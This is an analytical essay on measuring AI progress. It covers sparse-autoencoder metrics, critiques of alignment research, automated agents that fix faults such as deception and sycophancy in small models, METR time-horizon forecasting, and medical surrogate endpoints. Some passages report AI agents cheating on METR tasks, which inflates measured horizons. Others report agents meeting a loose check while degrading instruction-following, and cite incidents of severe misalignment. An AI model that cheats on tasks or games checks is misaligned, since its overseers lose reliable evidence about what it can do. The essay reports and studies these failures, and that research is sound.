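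None of the alternative metrics separated the SAEs as clearly as plain reconstruction error. This may help explain why researchers kept going back to it, since a clear result is attractive even when its connection to usefulness is doubtful. The most reliable alternative Chanin found tests for concepts in 113 datasets, up from five in the original version. People are still looking for uses for SAEs, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites new work on filtering training data and building search models with them. Whether these uses count in the programme's favour still depends on how SAEs compare with simpler methods.

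### Safety work that may miss the main difficulty

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in July 2022 that most of it was making progress on the wrong problems. He predicts that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it trained on, and that its good behaviour won't carry over nearly as well. Evolution, for instance, selected humans for leaving descendants, but people invented birth control once they became clever enough. In his view, the hard part of alignment is keeping a system's goals fixed when its abilities expand in this way.

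The next premise is that most research has little to do with this. Soares thought many researchers were studying quirks of existing models or training them to answer moral questions, and that success at such work was almost no evidence about whether anyone could control a far more capable system. He compared the field to pandemic planners who put most of their effort into getting people to eat more healthily. He made an exception for interpretability and wanted more of it, but thought its researchers were aiming too low and could make progress without ever reaching the level that mattered.

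The argument is hard to test because its first two premises are predictions about systems that did not exist, and Soares did not expect much more evidence before the change came. If someone makes today's models behave well, Soares can reply that he never expected them to show the problem.

Other researchers dispute that work on present systems doesn't help. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were training image classifiers to notice when a label could have two meanings, as with a smiling face that has the word "sad" written on it. Armstrong told Soares that after years of work on the problem, philosophy and mathematics had contributed what they could, at least for a while, and that experiments were now producing the theoretical insights. Gorman added that researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can start on today. Soares was glad someone was doing this, but he couldn't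 see how it would help anyone direct a system whose abilities had outgrown its training.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for decades, made a different argument in 2025. It applies even to safety research that fully succeeds:

1. Company leaders and policymakers can understand some safety problems and not others.
2. They are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand looks unsolved, but they may well release it despite a problem they don't understand.
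3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
4. Some of the illegible problems could lead to catastrophe.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. One illegible problem he cites is whether AI systems can reason competently about philosophical questions. He also expects researchers and funders to neglect such problems for much the same reasons leaders do.

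The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that companies wait for legible problems to be solved before releasing a system. Suppose the legible problem will take three years to solve and the illegible one five. A company that waits only for the legible problem will release its system two years too early. If extra researchers solve that problem in one year, the company will release the system four years too early. But if the company was going to release the system after one year regardless, solving the legible problem by then only helps. Critics doubt that companies wait, since companies have released models with many well-known faults.

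Critics also object that work on a legible problem can help researchers solve a less legible one sooner. For example, they may have to learn how to align current models before they can align more capable ones. Dai responds by asking whether other, less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. His argument is strongest for a problem that is the last visible obstacle to a release and whose solution teaches researchers little about anything else.

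### Automated research on problems with benchmarks

AI systems can already do some alignment research when they can measure the result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours.

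Three to five public benchmarks defined success for each fault. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall, so an agent can't score well by concentrating on the easiest one.

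The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all comparisons on Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw bad behaviour out of another. These results are much better evidence than a rising score on the original benchmarks, because the agents weren't optimising for these tests. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

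The comparison with human researchers is less impressive than the averages suggest. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while proposals by six human researchers averaged 20%. But each run's result was the best of many attempts, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are.

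The agents also had to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, but the check was loose and would normally reject a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten of the chosen methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but ten out of ten suggests that the methods did weaken the model's ability to follow instructions. Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict something like this, since the agents gained nothing from preserving an ability more than the check required.

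Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed, so their results can't resolve Dai's worry about problems that nobody has learned to measure. Success on a model 4.7 times larger is also weak evidence about the kind of change Soares predicts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has nothing to work with when a fault has no benchmark, and they expect some serious faults to appear only during days of independent work, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

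Some of the research is moving towards harder problems. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, had Claude look for ways for weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones, as people may need to do with systems more capable than themselves. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But here the agent was optimising for Petri results, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

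### The case for shared tasks

The history of speech recognition is a good argument for measurable progress. In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, complained that the field attracted money through glamour and produced very little reliable knowledge, and American funding largely stopped. The linguist Mark Liberman has described how Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, revived it in the 1980s. Wayne gave competing teams the same data and a well-defined task, and had a neutral agency score the results. Sponsors could see whether their money was producing results, and researchers could see which methods worked. According to Liberman, error rates on shared tasks typically fell by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements.

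The statistician David Donoho gives this arrangement much of the credit for the success of machine learning. He describes it as a public set of training data, competitors with the same task, and a referee who automatically scores their entries on hidden data. Anyone can enter, and a method can win without being fashionable or coming from a famous laboratory. Without a score, experts might have been slower to accept the success of simple statistical methods in the 1987 speech test.

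Small gains also add up when later researchers build on whichever method won. Chanin makes this point about SAEs, where each new design starts from the last winner. If the metric doesn't rank designs reliably, researchers accumulate changes that only looked better instead of real improvements.

Work that nobody can measure can go wrong for years without anyone noticing. Soares estimated that the theoretical research he favoured would take about a century at the pace of the previous decade, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was heading in the right direction. SAE researchers discovered their problem through further measurement, by adding tests that were closer to what they wanted and comparing SAEs with simple methods.

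The history of speech recognition is a less certain guide to alignment, though. A transcript with fewer errors is very nearly what the customer wants, whereas passing today's safety tests is only a small part of what people want from a powerful AI system. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, so the problem became measurable only after the incidents.

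Holmström and Milgrom's idea of separate jobs could help find such problems sooner. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour, so agents could work on many of the faults that already have benchmarks. People on fixed salaries could then look for faults without benchmarks and write tests for them. Their employers would still need a way to judge this work, such as checking whether the new tests catch failures the old ones missed.

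## What it takes to extrapolate a rising line

A forecast that AI will do most software work by a given date depends on the sixth premise, that the trend will continue.

People most often extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors search the chart of time horizons for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the line going up. The time horizon is also a fair test of extrapolation because it has a natural unit and no fixed maximum, so a forecaster can extend the trend without running into a ceiling of 100%.

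### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

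An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time for the task, t:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. The values of h and β are those that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

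The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The function σ reaches 0.8 when the quantity in its brackets is log 4, which gives:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours if β is 1, but only 30 minutes if β is 0.5. The 50% and 80% horizons often differ greatly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes.

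METR repeats this for successive models and plots each horizon against the model's release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height and exponential growth looks like a straight line. METR fits a line through the models that set a new record when they came out, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Nor does it necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

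METR's human completion times come from testers who have about five years' experience on average but have never seen the project before. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

### How much the line depends on METR's choices

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and published new estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The set grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also fixed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or that were easy to cheat on. It then retested 14 of the earlier models. The table shows some of their 50% horizons in minutes.

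| Model | First set of tasks | Revised set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the first set of tasks and nearly 60 times as long on the revised set, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

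The doubling time depends even more on where the line starts. With the revised estimates, it is 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. All three describe the past accurately, but they lead to very different forecasts. If today's best model has a horizon of 12 hours, the best model in two years will have a horizon of about 160 hours (roughly a working month) with a doubling time of 196 days, or about 3,500 hours (nearly two working years) with a doubling time of 89 days.

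The human times are also noisy. In a March 2026 analysis, METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. The highest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

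A few unusual results can also move the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks that should have been easy, which flattened the fitted curve. When METR recalculated as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the 50% horizon to about seven hours, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

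Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so it was difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

An agent's measured time horizon also depends on how METR scores cheating. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which an agent passed without doing the task. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. Counting a cheat as a failure may be too harsh, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do, and leaving the run out assumes that agents cheat equally often on tasks they can and can't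 solve. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which amounts to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

An error that affects all models equally does the least harm to a forecast. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the line would have the same slope, and any milestone would arrive one doubling time later than predicted. But several of these errors mainly affect the newest models, whose horizons are close to the limit of METR's tasks. A statistical mistake that METR corrected in March had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a fifth and affected older ones less. Errors like that make the line too steep, so the forecast gets worse the further anyone extends it.

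### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published another revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as evidence about AI's ability to speed up AI research. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The horizon still grows exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. That is slower than January's doubling time of 89 days, but the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed, because METR changed the tasks again and the data include newer models.

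The revision also covers work that software can't easily mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the tests. Both tasks are closer than ordinary programming to how a researcher chooses what to work on.

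It is unclear how badly the models did at designing tests. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. But the first statement suggests that models can't do this work yet, while the second suggests that they have improved a lot in a year and may soon succeed.

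A forecaster can't extrapolate much from either statement. The ratings are ordinal, so a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is an improvement of unknown size. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. The clearest trend is therefore in the part of AI research that software can check, and anyone who extends it to all AI research has to assume that judgement will improve at the same pace.

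### Hours on METR's tasks and minutes at work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the benchmark trend already fails to describe work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at tasks of different lengths given to them by company employees. Naam uses these figures to calculate an 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

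Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the one the company's data give directly, because he adjusted the success rate upwards to allow for failures the agent did not cause. In those cases, researchers had given the agent ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, or the tools it used had broken down.

He compares these figures with the horizons people would expect from METR's benchmark. METR has not measured all the newest models, so he estimates their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting about five points as one doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal horizon of 16 minutes, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its internal horizon of nine minutes. Part of each gap could come from the conversion, because it extends an old relationship to models that METR had not tested.

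A bigger problem is that the two horizons measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the project, while an AI company's estimates are presumably closer to how long the work would take its own staff. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might be as much as ten times faster than METR's testers. If so, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would take METR's testers about 160 minutes, and the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33 times to about three. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the real gap could be anywhere from about three to 33 times.

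METR's tasks also differ from real work in being self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to mark the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several other differences that METR acknowledges. The original tasks never involve working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong, because OpenAI's internal success rates have risen as well, but these differences are a good reason to expect AI to succeed less often at work than on METR's tasks.

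OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 gives a better idea of the level and the growth. The table shows how often agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

We can roughly estimate a horizon at OpenAI from these figures by treating each group of tasks as having a single length (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and putting METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of around five months, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

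The 80% figures are especially rough because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table. Naam says that from June to October the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is widening. But the same data also support a much less pessimistic view, because over seven months agents became nearly three times as likely to complete a four-to-eight-hour task. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

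One possible explanation is that some failures are unrelated to task length. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If 10% of requests are impossible because of missing information or broken tools, the 50% horizon falls only to 96 minutes, but the 80% horizon halves to 15 minutes. If 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any length, however capable it is. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for these failures, but his answer depends heavily on how many failures he attributes to bad requests and broken tools.

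Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. According to OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The overall success rate therefore depends on what researchers ask for. If half the requests are for monitoring and half are for this kind of code, the average is 52%. If agents then improve by five percentage points at both, but researchers grow more ambitious and make only 30% of their requests for monitoring, the average falls to 46%. An internal trend can understate progress because, unlike a benchmark, it doesn't hold the tasks fixed.

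OpenAI's data show that a METR horizon of ten hours doesn't mean an agent can take over ten hours of a researcher's normal work. The growth rates are harder to compare. METR reports that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from very different levels. This suggests that a trend line can give the wrong level of ability for some kind of work and still give roughly the right growth rate. If that were true at OpenAI, a 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. If the 80% horizon grows much more slowly, the delay could be many years. Seven months of OpenAI figures and a single snapshot from Google are not enough to tell which is right.

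### The record of simple trends

Whatever their faults, trend lines have predicted AI progress better than people who expected it to stop. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, notes that until roughly a decade ago, machines couldn't easily identify objects in pictures, transcribe speech or resolve simple ambiguities in language, as people could. AI systems then caught up on the long-standing benchmarks for all three. Many prominent claims about what AI can't do have soon proved wrong. Karnofsky doubts that flawed benchmarks explain this apparent progress, because practical uses of AI grew quickly over the same period.

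Extrapolations from METR's chart have mostly been too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 56 minutes. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the best model a year later should have had a horizon of about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the low end of its wide margin of error was five hours. A doubling time of four months would have given seven and a half hours, which is within that margin. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January revision, METR noted in its first report that progress might have sped up to a doubling every three to five months since 2024. But METR had only six data points for the faster rate, and it made the slower one its main result.

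Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making forecasts for 2026 when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the researcher's forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

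This record is evidence that experts are often too pessimistic about benchmarks, but it does not establish that extrapolated lines are accurate. The seven-month line was off by a factor of four after one year, though it was still closer than a forecast of no progress or a slowdown would have been.

A crude trend line can predict progress better than someone who understands the technology. An expert who predicts that progress will stop usually knows of a real obstacle, such as a shortage of training data. But thousands of other researchers also know about the obstacle and are looking for a way around it, and the expert's prediction is right only if they all fail. The line already reflects how often such efforts succeeded in the past, though it doesn't show how they succeeded.

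A simple rule from probability theory gives a rough idea of how much confidence a long record deserves. Suppose a trend has an unknown but constant chance of surviving each year, and it has survived n years so far. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession then puts the probability that it will survive k more years at:

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

For a trend that has lasted seven years, the rule gives an 89% chance of it lasting one more year, 62% for five more and 44% for ten. It crudely assumes that the chance of the trend continuing each year is constant and initially unknown, and anyone with real knowledge of the causes should be able to do better. But the rule explains why the same seven years of data can justify a confident forecast for next year and a much weaker one for the middle of the next decade.

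Moore's law supports both this caution and the optimism. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling about once a year. Growth continued for more than 50 years, but in 1975 Moore had to change the doubling time to two years, which reduces growth over a decade from about 1,000 times to 32 times. Processor clock speeds had risen along with the number of components, but they more or less stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Anyone who had used the growth in components to predict clock speeds would have been badly wrong, even though the number of components kept growing.

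People also tend to remember the trends that lasted. Moore's law has a name because it held, and nobody has counted how many straight lines on charts of AI progress ended without anyone noticing.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Some recent evidence suggests that the line is getting steeper. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, gives its conclusions but not most of the evidence for them, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative.

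METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data include three internal models that are better than any the public has seen.

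Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, notes that with public models alone one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

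For a forecast, the cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. If Anthropic had just bought computers faster, the effect would end when its money ran out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. In that case, better models might speed up the work on the next ones, and a straight line would underestimate progress.

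Naam offers two other explanations. He points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than pushing ahead of them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training compute. METR thinks that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of it.

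Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls in October, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

METR also says it might have overestimated the acceleration, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison period. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises another possible problem with Anthropic's index, which is that the company may optimise harder for the benchmarks it uses internally. The figure of 1.9 also assumes that the index has equal steps. The assessment is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster at well-specified tasks, but weaker evidence that this is true of everything else.

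Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports this distinction with public data. It found acceleration on three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no clear acceleration on a fourth metric, which tests models in a set-up that recent training has not focused on, but it had too little early data to rule out acceleration there.

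### When to extend a line

A forecaster needs a measure that will still mean the same thing when the forecast is checked. METR ran some of the same models on its old and new tasks, so people can compare the two sets. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the revised set as nearly saturated, only weeks after its release. Longer tasks are also much harder to calibrate. A 1,000-hour task would take one person about six months, and METR would need several people to attempt it to get a reliable human time. METR could therefore become unable to measure the trend while models are still improving.

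The forecaster also needs to know what has been driving the trend and whether it will last, because a good fit to past data is almost no help in predicting a slowdown. METR found that exponential growth fits the history of time horizons much better than linear growth does, but an S-shaped curve that will eventually flatten looks almost exactly like an exponential at first.

Reinforcement learning is one suspected cause of the fast pace of progress. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, when this kind of training takes up a sizable share of companies' computing. Suppose a company spends 99 units of compute on ordinary training and one unit on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises total compute by only 9%. A second tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies it by more than five. If progress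 depends on how fast reinforcement learning grows, it will be harder to sustain once that growth requires such large increases in total compute. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is no sign that this has happened yet. METR also saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

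Successful predictions are better evidence for a trend than a close fit to old data, provided someone wrote them down beforehand. With three doubling times to choose from, someone can easily find one afterwards that would have been right. A useful test would be to publish a forecast from each now, along with the tasks and the rule for scoring cheating, and see which comes closest in a year. So far the shorter doubling times have done better than the seven-month one.

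Finally, forecasters have to check that the trend is related to the outcome they want to predict. Maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests, so a forecast of merged code needs its own data. OpenAI's internal success rates measure research at an AI company much more directly than any benchmark does. To predict when agents will reliably complete a day's research, a manager should start with the rise from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks and look at each kind of work separately. Seven months of data can support a forecast for perhaps the next few months. METR's chart covers seven years, but using it to predict research at OpenAI first requires an estimate of how the two are related. OpenAI's success rates are among the first data that make such an estimate possible.

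## How to tell gains on a proxy from gains on the target

Medical researchers have long had to predict slow outcomes from quick measurements. A trial that waits to see whether patients live longer needs many patients and often several years. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming call this a powerful incentive to look for smaller and shorter designs. A quick measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about is called a surrogate endpoint. Examples include blood pressure instead of heart attacks, and tumour size instead of survival.

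### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who have had a heart attack have frequent irregular heartbeats, and their risk of dying from heart trouble is almost four times as high. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these heartbeats. As Fleming and DeMets recount in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for patients with dangerous or severe symptoms, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them.

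The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. Doctors first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already worked on the surrogate for every patient in the trial. For encainide, 432 patients got the drug and 425 a placebo; for flecainide, 323 got the drug and 318 a placebo.

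The researchers stopped both arms early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart trouble | 17 | 5 |
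| Other causes | 3 | 5 |

Moricizine later turned out to raise the risk of death too. Patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die, but that comparison between patients couldn't show what would happen when a drug suppressed the beats.

### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can safely replace the true outcome. Let T be the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment a patient gets. His two main criteria are:

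P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The surrogate has to help predict the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect. Once you know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they got should not improve your prediction of the outcome. Irregular heartbeats did help predict the risk of death. But patients on the drugs had fewer of them and still died more often, so irregular heartbeats can't have captured the drugs' whole effect.

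It is usually easy to check that a surrogate is informative but very hard to check that it captures everything, so it is tempting to assume that it does. Begg and Leung's *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* discusses a proposal by Day and Duffy for trials of breast cancer screening. Relying on Prentice's criterion, Day and Duffy calculated that using patients' features at diagnosis as a surrogate would shorten a trial and give more information about the effect on mortality. Both benefits depend entirely on whether the criterion holds.

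The main lesson, as Fleming and DeMets put it, is that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Researchers need to know whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, and to find out they have to compare the two effects across many trials.

HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and patients with higher counts tend to do better. Fleming and DeMets looked at 16 major trials of HIV drugs. Treatment significantly improved the CD4 count in seven of the eight trials where it reduced progression to AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. The likelihood ratio is (7/8) / (6/8), or about 1.17, so seeing a better CD4 count would raise the probability that a drug works from 50% to only 54%. Sixteen trials are too few for a precise figure, but the CD4 count was clearly a poor proxy for whether a drug worked.

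A surrogate can also work for one treatment and fail for another. In 50 trials of diets and drugs that lower cholesterol, cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths by 1%. In a later trial, another drug, simvastatin, cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates to decide which treatments deserve a large trial, and measuring the true outcome in that trial.

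### From treatments to training methods

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, argues that the field overlooks methods that safety engineers and others have developed over decades for measuring risk. The medical work on surrogates is just as useful to people who build benchmarks. The benchmark score is the surrogate, the target is the true outcome, and anything a developer does to improve a model, such as making it larger or training it on more code, is the treatment.

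Measuring how each change a developer made affected both the benchmark score and the target would help show whether gains on one carry over to the other. This would be stronger evidence than the correlation people often cite to defend a benchmark, that better models do better both on it and at real work. The correlation doesn't show that raising the score improves the work, just as longer survival among patients with fewer irregular heartbeats doesn't show that suppressing irregular heartbeats prolongs life.

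Suppose that making a model larger raises its benchmark score by 10 points and the share of its patches that maintainers accept by 6 points. Reinforcement learning on short repair tasks raises the score by 15 points but the share by only 1 point. Large models would still tend to beat small ones on both measures, so the overall correlation could be high. But the score, though a good guide to the effect of size, would greatly overstate the effect of the new training. A benchmark that has proved reliable for one kind of change therefore needs to be checked again for the next.

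Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail. They stress that doctors can only speculate about which applied in a particular trial. The coding examples in the table are invented.

| Why the surrogate misleads | In medicine | On a coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't on the path to the outcome | Irregular beats may be a sign of a damaged heart, not what kills the patient | High scores and useful work may both come from the model's size |
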